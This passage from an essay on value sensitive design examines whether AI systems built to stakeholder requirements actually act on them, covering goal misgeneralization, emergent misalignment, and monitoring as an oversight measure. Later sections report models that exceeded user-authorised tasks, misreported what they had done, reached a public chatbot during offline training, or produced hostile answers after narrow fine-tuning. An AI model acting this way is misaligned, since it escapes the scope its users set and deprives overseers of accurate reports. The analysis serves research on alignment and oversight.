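The definition has more difficulty with unintended harms. A recommender system designed to serve its customers may steadily show them only what they already believe. Because the designers did not intend this, the system does not embody the harm under the definition. Defenders of the definition reply that once such an effect is systematic, the designers have a duty to redesign the system to counter it, and that until they do, the system fails to embody a value that it should. This assigns blame sensibly,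 but only after somebody has noticed the effect. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel himself holds that AI systems are more prone to unintended consequences than older technology because they learn.

On this account, a design embodies a value only if it succeeds. Interviews and a well-written specification show which values the designers intended, but finding out whether the product embodies them requires seeing how it behaves in proper use. Van de Poel recommends testing prototypes for this purpose, though he also writes that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the intended values. Premise 1 is therefore safe as a claim about what designs can do, but it gives no grounds for believing that a particular car embodies safety, or that a system that keeps learning will continue to embody it.

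### From a value to a requirement

A value such as safety gives an engineer little guidance on its own about what to build. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, van de Poel (2013) proposed the values hierarchy to connect values to design requirements. Values are at the top of the hierarchy. Norms are in the middle and state what respecting a value means in a particular setting. Requirements are at the bottom and are specific enough to build and check.

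One of his examples is housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and the norms include enough living space and laying nests. Designers can then specify living space as at least 450 cm² of floor per hen, with a height of 40 cm over at least 65 per cent of the area.

That floor area is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. At the lecture that the Delft Design for Values Institute reported, somebody asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said his approach does not cover it. A team can therefore derive precise, checkable requirements from a value even when the value's keenest supporters would refuse to build the product.

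People want each lower item in the hierarchy for the sake of the one above it. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, contribute to it, enable it or remove an obstacle to it, but it does not follow logically from it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, take privacy as an example. In one setting, stakeholders might interpret privacy as informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Consent might then become an opt-in box, and confidentiality might become homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. In another setting, the same list might be inadequate or irrelevant.

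The connections between values and design requirements are loose, so people can debate each one separately. Designers can also start from an existing requirement and keep asking what it is for until they reach a value that nobody had written down.

Many disagreements begin above the level of norms, with what the value is. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy and follows each into the design of a health app:

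- If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible, store it anonymously where it can, and delete it after a while.
- If privacy is control over one's own data, the app needs an interface where users choose who sees what, and a database that keeps track of their choices.
- If privacy means that information flows as the norms of its setting allow, to a doctor but not an employer, designers have to establish those norms beforehand and build them in.

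A team that moves straight from the word "privacy" to a list of features has picked one conception of privacy, perhaps without noticing. The Delft Design for Values Institute's report suggests adding a fourth level to the hierarchy to make this choice visible. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, warn that people often overlook how much requirements depend on the conception behind them.

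### A threshold for braking

Designers can follow the hierarchy from a value down to a single number. Suppose the value is pedestrian safety and the norm is that a car yields to anyone who is about to cross. A car cannot observe intentions, so the requirement must refer to something the car can compute. The designers might require the car to brake whenever the estimated probability that a person will cross exceeds a threshold.

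Call that probability p. Let B be the cost of braking for somebody who was not going to cross, and H the cost of a collision. To keep the sum simple, assume that braking always prevents the collision, that driving on always causes one if the person crosses, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × B

expected cost of driving on = p × H

Braking is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

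p > B / (B + H)

Two hypothetical groups of stakeholders weigh a collision against a needless stop differently. Passengers dislike being thrown forward and worry about the car behind, so they count a collision as 99 times as bad as a needless stop. People who walk along the road count it as 999 times as bad. A woman is standing at the kerb with her phone, and the car estimates a 0.5 per cent probability that she will cross.

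| | Passengers | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 |
| H | 99 | 999 |
| Threshold | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected cost of braking | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Expected cost of driving on | 0.495 | 4.995 |
| Decision | Drive on | Brake |

The two groups agree on the value, the norm and the estimate, but disagree about how many needless stops are acceptable to prevent one collision. A threshold of 1 per cent allows up to 99, and a threshold of 0.1 per cent allows up to 999.

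The designers could compromise by averaging either the two thresholds or the two costs of a collision, but the car would act differently in each case. Averaging the thresholds gives 0.55 per cent, and the car drives on. Averaging the costs gives 549, which sets the threshold at about 0.18 per cent, so the car brakes. The designers cannot find out which average to use by interviewing either group.

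Anyone with access to the code can read the threshold, object to it and change it, but the probability comes from a learned component. Suppose its training videos showed few wheelchair users, and it estimates a 0.5 per cent chance that a man in a wheelchair will cross when the real chance is 2 per cent. With the passengers' threshold, the car drives on. By the passengers' own weights it should have braked, because the expected loss is 1.98 for driving on and 0.98 for braking.

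The car has still met its requirement, and engineers could prove that it always will, because the requirement refers only to the estimate. The norm was about people who are about to cross. The designers can also require the estimates to be accurate for each kind of pedestrian. To check whether the component meets that requirement, they would have to compare its estimates with records of who crossed, because they could not tell from reading the code.

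So even if designers do what premise 2 requires, and do it well, the stakeholders' values may be reflected only in the threshold. Whether the car acts on those values depends on premise 3.

### When values conflict

Setting the threshold requires measuring a jolt to the passengers and the death of a pedestrian on the same scale. Some stakeholders will refuse to do that, and many designs involve values that are even harder to compare. Jeroen van den Hoven, Gert-Jan Lokhorst and van de Poel wrote in 2012 about "moral overload", which occurs when someone has to honour several values that cannot all be satisfied at once.

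The makers of a self-driving car face such a conflict between transparency and privacy. To explain why a car swerved, investigators would like the full recording from its cameras. The recording would also show people who never agreed to appear in it, much like those crossing the plaza in Kahn's study. Van de Poel lists four ways to deal with a conflict between values, which would apply here roughly as follows.

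The makers could put both values on a common scale, as in cost-benefit analysis, and keep recordings for as long as the gain in transparency outweighs the loss of privacy. They could set a minimum for each value, for example by saving the thirty seconds before any sudden manoeuvre and deleting everything else within a day. They could specify the values differently, so that transparency means access for accident investigators and privacy means that nobody else gets the footage. Or they could invent something, such as a recorder that stores people's positions and movements but not their faces.

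Invention is the most attractive of these because, if it works, nobody has to give anything up. But it carries a risk when a component is opaque. If the network swerved because of something about a person's face or clothing, the recorder has discarded the information needed to explain why.

Conflicts between people need different treatment from conflicts between values. Stakeholders may disagree about whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means, or what it requires in a given case. Designers using value sensitive design can look for features that most stakeholders want (value flows) and features that some strongly oppose (value dams). They usually include the flows and leave out the dams. Stakeholders can also negotiate, but van de Poel warns that a negotiated design may suit the most powerful parties and still be morally unacceptable. He also points out that people can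 agree on a requirement without agreeing on the reasons for it. The passengers might accept a lower speed near schools because it makes needless stops gentler, and the pedestrians because it makes collisions less deadly.

Aizenberg and van den Hoven take the top of the hierarchy from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union rather than leaving it to negotiation. Human dignity comes first, followed by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. Beneath those are values familiar from discussions of AI, such as non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety. Stakeholders then work out what each value requires in their own setting.

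They chose the Charter because it is the most widely shared and institutionalised set of values among the member states, and they accept that other societies may choose differently. They treat the rights as statements of moral value, not as case law, so a design team may end up with requirements stricter than the law. If no technical solution meets those requirements, the team can trace them upwards to see which right would suffer, and it may have to conclude that AI would do harm in that setting and should not be used. This deals with the battery cage question better than van de Poel did in his lecture.

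Human rights help to determine which values a design must respect, so a majority of customers could not remove non-discrimination from the list. They give much less guidance on how to weigh those values against each other. In Aizenberg and van den Hoven's scheme, privacy serves freedom and equality, while transparency serves freedom and solidarity. Because both serve freedom, the makers of the recorder cannot decide which should give way by appealing to the higher values. Aizenberg and van den Hoven leave such tensions to deliberation in each case. Similarly, the right to life is relevant to the braking threshold but doesn't determine whether it should be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

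### Who is asked, and whether they are right

Designers usually decide who counts as a stakeholder, so they have a good deal of influence over which values stakeholders express. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list this as an open question, along with how to tell when stakeholders have reached consensus and whether an outside body should certify the process.

Pozzi and Tacq (2024) argue in *From design intentions to critical practice* that people with little influence are the least likely to be invited into a project early, and that many projects have no clear beginning. They discuss software that scores a patient's risk of opioid misuse. It developed out of older record-keeping systems, so designers had no early stage at which to ask patients about their values. The score may draw on a criminal record or a history of sexual assault. If the score is wrong and a doctor trusts it over what the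 patient says, the patient has no good way of being believed.

Pozzi and Tacq favour adding a fourth activity to the usual three investigations, a continuing inquiry into whether a technology already in use still serves the values that matter. They also want methods that outsiders can use without the owner's help. Their model is Turkopticon, a tool that shows workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, reviews written by other workers. This approach is promising where outsiders can build on a product, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a pedestrian who objects to the threshold inside somebody else's car.

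Even a perfectly chosen group of stakeholders may want the wrong things. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, but their belief does not make discrimination valuable. According to Van de Poel, Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that value sensitive design lacks a normative basis.

Van de Poel holds that values are what people have reason to value, whether or not they do. He therefore tells designers to critically examine what stakeholders say they value, if possible in a shared deliberation, and to stay open to values that nobody mentioned. This fits Veluwenkamp's claim that a controlled machine should track normative reasons. But the method does not give deliberators the standard they need for rejecting a stated value.

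He replies that other critics have made the opposite complaint, that the approach too readily assumes universal values. Since designers work amid moral disagreement, he thinks committing the method to one moral theory would be a mistake. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, takes a similar approach to AI in general, looking for principles that treat people fairly and have wide support even among people who disagree about what is valuable.

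This is a fair defence of a general-purpose method, but it means each project has to get its ethical commitments from somewhere else, such as the Charter. A carmaker could consult passengers and pedestrians with equal care, adopt the passengers' threshold, and reasonably claim to have practised value sensitive design, but a pedestrian could not judge from that claim whether the threshold was acceptable.

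Another worry is that teams will rely on technological fixes. A team that has to choose a braking threshold may never ask whether the street needs a lower speed limit. Van de Poel accepts that too much attention to technology can lead people to work on the problems they can solve instead of the real ones.

### What teams have done with it

There is less evidence from practice than the method's long history would suggest. In *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, Winkler and Spiekermann-Hoff (2018) identified 17 studies that carried out all three of the method's investigations. Even in these, the technical investigations relied mostly on the researchers' own background knowledge, and only some also drew on what stakeholders had said. Winkler and Spiekermann-Hoff found it disturbing that most projects did not engage with the technical level at all, and called for structured methods that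 others could reproduce.

Published studies may miss what companies do privately. Still, designers have to turn values into working parts during the technical investigation, so the gap is in the evidence that matters most to the argument. Six years later, van de Poel made much the same complaint. He knew of few good examples where a team had handled several values throughout a design and someone had then systematically evaluated the result. Most of the effort had gone into eliciting and specifying values and dealing with conflicts between them.

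*Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) examines the cards, worksheets and websites meant to help developers build AI responsibly. The researchers started with 63 toolkits and excluded those for other users, those about regulation and those with no sign of recent use. From the remaining six, they picked two with comparable features, one from Nokia and one from MIT. They ran four online workshops of two and a half hours with 17 early-career AI researchers, eleven of them master's students.

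In one exercise, participants matched the cards in Nokia's toolkit to a list of values from value sensitive design. The researchers report that those values align closely with ones common in responsible AI, such as fairness and transparency. Worked examples and open-ended questions helped participants understand the values, and the researchers turned their findings into six guidelines for toolkit designers. They also cite an earlier review which found that toolkits encourage developers to involve stakeholders but give little guidance on how to find or engage them.

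These results show how well toolkits teach. Nobody in the workshops had to build a stakeholder's value into a trained model. Two of the four authors worked at Nokia's own research laboratory, though the team removed the makers' names from the toolkit before showing it to participants. Agreeing on a list of values, as the passengers and pedestrians did, is also easier than turning those values into design requirements.

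In 2021 the IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, published IEEE 7000, a formal standard for this work, after a project that began in 2016. The International Organization for Standardization adopted it in 2022. In value-based engineering, a method built on the standard, a team first studies the planned system, its setting and the people it will affect. It then looks for values by drawing on three traditions in ethics, asking about harms and benefits, effects on people's character, and duties. Finally, it ranks the values and derives "ethical value requirements", which may be technical or organisational. At this point the team does a threat analysis for low-risk systems and a fuller impact assessment for high-risk ones. Under this method, a company should also be willing to give up an investment if it cannot resolve the ethical concerns.

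This partly answers Manders-Huits, since the team applies ethical theory to the stakeholders' answers instead of only collecting them. Bednar and Spiekermann studied the elicitation step in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) and found that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology. They conclude that designers should draw on several theories. Their finding supports the standard's way of discovering values, but it does not show whether the finished products embody them.

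The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would apply value-based engineering to its web portal, mein.wien, and aim for at least one certification under the standard. A certificate would be evidence that the team had followed the process. Van de Poel counts value-based engineering among the approaches that still lack good methods for validating the result.

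## Whether a learned system keeps the values it was designed for

A team can follow IEEE 7000 fully and still not know how its product will behave. To predict its behavior, the team also needs Premise 3, which is that a system built to the stakeholders' requirements will act on them, including in new situations. When somebody writes the program line by line, competent engineering is mostly enough to make this true. For a learned component, it is an empirical claim, and the evidence so far supports only a weaker version.

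### The tax office

Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax department that chooses a neural network to pick out declarations for extra scrutiny. The inputs might include the tax a person owes, the exemptions they use, any past suspicion of fraud, and details such as age, sex and home address, and the output is yes or no. The network could learn to imitate experienced civil servants, or it could learn from which examined declarations turned out to be fraudulent and select the cases most likely to lead to a detection.

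One value at stake is freedom from bias, which the designers turn into requirements. They remove ethnicity from the inputs, along with postcodes, which can stand in for it. They also make sure that the training data represent the population and contain no prejudiced decisions for the network to copy. Umbrello and van de Poel hold that these steps do not guarantee an unbiased result. The trained network may still behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote and nobody could easily derive from its inputs. They call such a bias emergent, because it arises from learning without anyone intending or foreseeing it, and opaque, because people may not find it by inspecting the network.

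They don't describe how this could happen, but an invented case shows one way. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 taxpayers are recent immigrants, who cheat no more often than anyone else. Half of the immigrants had several employers during the year, and half claimed relief for relatives abroad. Among the other 9,000, one in ten had several employers and one in ten claimed the relief. Assume the two facts are unrelated within each group. If the network flags everyone who had several employers and claimed the relief, it flags 250 immigrants and 90 others, so immigrants make up 74 per cent of those flagged but only a tenth of the taxpayers.

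An official who checked each input separately would have seen a weaker pattern, because immigrants make up 36 per cent of people with several employers and 36 per cent of people claiming the relief. Finding a few early cases of fraud among people with both features could push the network towards this rule. There would then be few other cases to compare them with, because the department learns about fraud only in the declarations it examines.

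In value sensitive design, "emergent bias" originally meant bias that arises in use, usually some time after the design is finished, because social knowledge or values have changed or because the users are not the people the designers expected. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) traces the term to a 1996 paper by Friedman and Nissenbaum. The program stays the same in those cases, but in the tax office the program itself changes, and a team that watched only its users would miss that change.

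Umbrello and van de Poel think the department could make a biased outcome much less likely by having the network optimise for fairness as well as for catching fraud. But a network can only optimise for a particular measure of fairness, and Simon and colleagues report that researchers have proposed more than twenty. They also describe the dispute over COMPAS, software that American judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that it systematically overestimated the risk for black defendants. The maker replied that its predictions were about equally accurate for every ethnicity. A network could learn to satisfy the maker's measure perfectly and still wrongly label black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than other defendants.

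Premise 3 can fail in two ways here. Van de Poel says that a system "disembodies" a value if it originally embodied that value but adapts so that it no longer serves it under normal circumstances. A tax network that keeps learning in use could start out fair and lose its fairness. Or it could come out of training with the biased rule already in place, in which case it never embodied fairness. The difference matters for the remedies, because only in the first case is there an earlier fair version to restore.

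### One requirement, many trained systems

The general objection is that a requirement constrains the training process, but many different behaviours would fit the same constraints, and training produces only one of them. Designers can use the requirement to choose the data, the reward and the tests, but these do not determine what the system does in cases they leave out.

Suppose a tax declaration consists of ten yes-or-no entries, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible declarations. If the network trains on 1,000 of them and classifies every one correctly, it might still put each of the remaining 24 in either class. So 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 different rules fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them gives the answer the designers wanted in all 24 remaining cases.

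This exaggerates the danger, because learning algorithms favour some rules over others, often simpler ones, which is why trained systems can usually handle new cases. But the rule that is easiest for a network to learn need not be the one its designers intended. For example, the program that told wolves from huskies by the snow had found an easy rule that fitted its photographs.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

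Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on simple video games using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In one game, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and mostly ignored the coin.

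The reward was exactly what the designers meant. But in training an agent that went right scored as well as one that went for the coin, and going right seems to have been easier to learn. Two of the other games went much the same way:

- An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. In a maze with a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went for the gem, in 89 per cent of the 102 trials that the researchers counted.
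- An agent earned points for opening chests, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before it opened the remaining chests, although spare keys were worth nothing.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish such failures from incompetence. Take a record τ of an agent's moves in a new environment. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of those moves if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) their probability if it is following a policy that does not optimise for anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and yet, on average,

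p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The agent is plainly pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that has lost its skill may do harm by accident, but one that keeps its skill can do more harm because it uses that skill to reach the wrong result.

A test score can conceal whether an agent has learned the right goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small advantage could have come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck, rather than from seeking the coin. In one level the trained agent ran past the coin and then jumped up and down indefinitely.

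More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents became far better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. An agent in a maze game needed more variation. It had learned to go to the top right corner because the cheese was always there, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the researchers had spread the cheese over quite a large area.

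These experiments used small networks playing simple games, so they show that a correct requirement can produce the wrong behaviour, but not how often this happens. They also make the remedy look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers knew they needed to vary the coin's position because they had designed the experiment around it. A carmaker would have to guess which feature of the training streets its car had learned to rely on.

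### Training a language model on the public's principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test of building stakeholders' values into an opaque model. The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's. They submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 passed moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

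Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the proportions of the two groups that agreed with it:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Statements needed a score of at least about 0.723 to be kept. A statement that 86 per cent of each group liked would score 0.74 and be kept, while one that all of group A and 70 per cent of group B liked would score 0.70 and be dropped.

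*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The threshold was high, since a statement needed the agreement of at least 72 per cent of each group to pass. But participants were grouped by their opinions, not by how a chatbot might affect them, so disabled participants scattered across both groups would have had no veto. The final list did include a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities.

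The team reworded the statements as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and used them in Constitutional AI, a training method developed by the AI company Anthropic. In this method, a language model uses written principles to choose the better of two responses, and training favours its choice. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the random seeds, so any difference in behaviour should come from the principles.

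The public's model showed less social bias than the other model on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Both models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why the scientific consensus is that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model declined to give opinions on political questions more often, so its answers resembled those of the American public slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because the participants had asked for impartiality. If so, a model can follow people's values even when its answers are less like theirs.

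This supports premise 3, because the principles that people chose changed the behaviour of an opaque model, mostly in directions that fit those principles. But the researchers had no direct measure of whether the model followed them. When they showed it a public principle about giving only well-supported information, it agreed that this was important, but agreeing with a principle is much easier than following it. They also left the model to settle any conflicts between principles. The experiment shows that the principles influenced behaviour, but premise 3 requires more than that. *C3AI* (2025) still says that nobody had investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle.

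### How far models follow their specifications

Companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to include the public's views in the Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected others, and did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

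The 80 per cent figure measures how often people's preferences agreed with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not whether ChatGPT follows it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably affected its interpretation, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the text. The survey is useful evidence about premise 2 because it shows a company eliciting values and revising its requirements, but it provides little evidence about premise 3.

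*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' rules. The premise was that a company's model should at least satisfy the company's own rules when another copy of the model acts as judge. For each rule, the researchers generated 20 prompts meant to make it hard to follow, 2,360 in all. On this measure, Anthropic's model followed its rules 81.6 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 75.9 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. Scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar, which lessens the worry that each model was lenient with itself. Google's figure deserves some caution because the researchers tested Gemini on rules written in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier research system.

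The judges were sometimes wrong. For example, one of OpenAI's rules required models to help prevent imminent harm, but to do so with a disclaimer and generic advice. Several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them down for it. Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the rule, since CPR does prevent imminent harm. In terms of the values hierarchy, the models broke the requirement but served the value behind it. A company that rewarded its models for passing this test would train them to be less useful in a cardiac arrest.

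OpenAI has since published its own test in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), with 596 prompts covering every section of the Spec that concerns text. GPT-4o, an older model, complied with the Spec on 72 per cent of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. Part of the rise reflects changes OpenAI made to the Spec after training the older models, but Guo and Wolfe think much of the improvement is genuine.

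The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. This may be a coincidence, but it would be good to have another company's model grade the same answers. The prompts are a more serious limitation because they describe simple, everyday situations and leave out tricks and agents working on long tasks. In both tests the models followed most of their rules most of the time, which is considerably better than chance but well short of the claim in premise 3. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, the research organisation GovAI sees significant gaps in the evidence about how models behave and how companies train them.

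### Failures that appear elsewhere

Training a model for one purpose can also change values that the training was not meant to affect. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding exchanges in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 per cent of the resulting model's answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

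Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, and it is the clearest case so far of a system losing values it once embodied. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, even though the code was the same, so the model apparently generalised from something about the deceit around the code rather than from the code itself. OpenAI researchers later found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the effect. That is reassuring for a team that knows it has the problem, but a team that customises a well-behaved model for a narrow job might not think to check for it.

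In the most recent example, OpenAI said on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

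The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's remark that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI had written down what its models should do and had strong commercial reasons to get it right, yet it trained a model that did this less well than its predecessor. It did not yet know why and plans to investigate. None of the press accounts gives a failure rate, and OpenAI itself set the standard that the model missed. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the idea that building a system to a requirement is enough to ensure that the system meets it.

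A defender of premise 3 could reply that designers can repair such failures once they find them, and there is good evidence for this. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated all ten failures they targeted. If machines can do this work, repairs could become quick and cheap, and each round would bring the system's behaviour closer to its requirements.

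But people had already noticed all ten of those failures and could tell whether a repair had worked. The biased tax rule is troublesome precisely because nobody has noticed it, so nobody would try to repair it. Fixing ten known failures out of ten is little evidence of how many unknown ones remain. A repair might even make matters worse if it removed the symptom that people could measure but left the wrong rule in place for cases that nobody tested. Still, the result gives companies a good reason to move effort from repairing failures to finding them, since discovery is the bottleneck when repairs are easy.

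### Designing for the whole life of a system

Umbrello and van de Poel accept that designers cannot foresee everything a learned system will do, so they extend value sensitive design over the system's whole life. Under their approach, designers keep treating the product as a prototype after release, monitor it for unexpected effects on people's values, and redesign it when they find any. Umbrello and van de Poel also want designers to state requirements that a test could show to be false, and to release the system in small steps.

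This change is sensible, but it means that Premise 3 no longer holds at launch. People can make it true later through repeated correction, provided they notice each failure in time.

Umbrello and van de Poel's worked example is Corona Datenspende, an app that let Germans donate health data from their smartwatches in 2020 to help track the pandemic. They consider whether employers might make such apps compulsory in practice, whether the data could identify people, and whether users might feel too safe and stop keeping their distance. These are reasonable concerns, and trials with real users would help with several of them, but they all come from what people do with the app. None involves a learned component drifting away from its values, so the example does not test the extension on the problem it was meant to solve.

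To monitor whether the network flags too many immigrants, the tax office has to know which taxpayers are immigrants. The designers removed ethnicity and postcodes to prevent bias, but if the tax office keeps no other record of them, it cannot detect bias either. It could hold the data separately, for auditors only, but it would then have to justify to taxpayers why it collects facts it promised not to use, and the audits would still find only the kinds of bias they tested for.

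Another approach is to have the system detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) tests this with an agent in CoinRun that can ask a supervisor for help. Asking for help consistently improved the agent's performance, but requests triggered by signals from its internal state came only after it had already made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all. The agent had not needed to register the coin during training, so its internal state did not change when the coin moved.

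External monitoring can do better, though it takes time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. That delay may be tolerable in a laboratory experiment, but a car would have driven a long way in that time.

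AI companies already practise something like life-cycle design, usually without calling it that. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document that the company revises as it learns from real use and public feedback. Together with tests like Guo and Wolfe's, this covers most of what Umbrello and van de Poel ask for. The Astra decision shows the approach at its best, since OpenAI found the failure before the public had the model. The approach worked because the company already knew it had to test whether the model stayed within scope.

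### Meta-values instead of moral machines

In his later work, Van de Poel, a leading advocate of designing for values, concedes more to its critics than one might expect. He traces unintended consequences to carelessness, to ignorance of what nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and to indeterminacy, where the outcome depends on events that have not yet happened. Designing for values mainly reduces carelessness, because it is a way of taking more care. Ignorance and indeterminacy remain, and both are worse for systems that learn. He concludes that designing for values is necessary but not sufficient.

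Researchers in machine ethics have instead proposed giving AI systems moral reasoning of their own so that they can keep themselves within bounds. Van de Poel rejects this. He thinks artificial moral intelligence is still very far off, partly because people do not fully understand their own moral abilities, and that if responsible AI depended on it, there would be good reason for a moratorium. He also expects such systems to backfire. When engineers add complex machinery to control an environment, the parts become more tightly coupled and cope less well with surprises, so unintended consequences may increase.

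His point about distance looks weaker than it did in 2023. Developers now routinely use language models to apply written principles, as OpenAI did when it had a model rank responses by the Spec. This falls well short of moral competence, but it gives machine ethicists a starting point. The other argument has held up better, and the difficulty with premise 3 strengthens it. A moral reasoner produced by training would be another learned component, so designers would have to find out whether it had learned the morality they intended or something that merely agreed with it in training. The judges that marked models down for explaining CPR were applying a moral rule badly.

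Van de Poel prefers what he calls meta-values, which govern how a system may change over time rather than what it decides in a particular case. He suggests reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability, and wants designers to build them in as hard constraints that learning cannot alter. For reversibility, a system could store copies of itself as it develops so that people could return to an earlier version, much as they can with software updates. He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context and may change.

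He also wants designers to leave people room to intervene. Engineers often remove that room to make a product safer. A chainsaw with a lock-out switch, for example, runs only if the user presses two controls at once, which keeps both hands away from the chain. Van de Poel accepts this for chainsaws, but thinks AI systems need to be more open to human correction because they will sometimes develop in unexpected ways. This would give people the power they lacked over Mary's unstoppable agent.

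The advantage of meta-values is that they need not depend on premise 3. An engineer can write ordinary code that stores old versions of a network, and anyone competent can check that it works. Reversibility then does not depend on whether the network has learned to value it. Some meta-values are harder to secure. Transparency about how a network came to change, for example, requires the kind of understanding that opacity prevents.

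Reversibility also helps with only one way premise 3 can fail. If a fair tax network becomes biased in use, the department can restore last year's version, but if the network was biased when it left training, every stored version has the same fault. The agent that ran past the coin had no earlier version that pursued it. Returning to an older version may also solve only part of the problem. OpenAI could keep offering GPT-6 Astra when it shelved the successor, but Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

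Van de Poel acknowledges part of this problem. He asks that people be able to reverse a system's development, not its consequences, and he accepts that some harm will occur before anyone corrects it. Restoring an older network does not undo the harm to a taxpayer who has spent a year under investigation because of a rule that nobody wrote. If all the stored versions are biased, the department will have to retrain the network from the start, keep it out of the decision, or return the decision to civil servants.

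## Whether people can check and understand an opaque system well enough

The tax department could retrain or withdraw its network only once somebody had found the bias. Premise 4 is that people can find such problems, and that they understand a system well enough to answer for it. These are different abilities. Testers might show that a car almost never hits anybody without knowing how it decides where to steer. An engineer might understand every line of an untested car's steering code and still be wrong about how the car copes with rain.

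In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always reads 10 per cent too high. A crew that knows about the error can still use the gauge to track how much fuel is left, even without knowing why it is wrong, but a new crew that nobody has told cannot. Knowing how an opaque component errs can therefore sometimes stand in for knowing how it works. However, few learned components err as regularly as this gauge.

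### What a clean record proves

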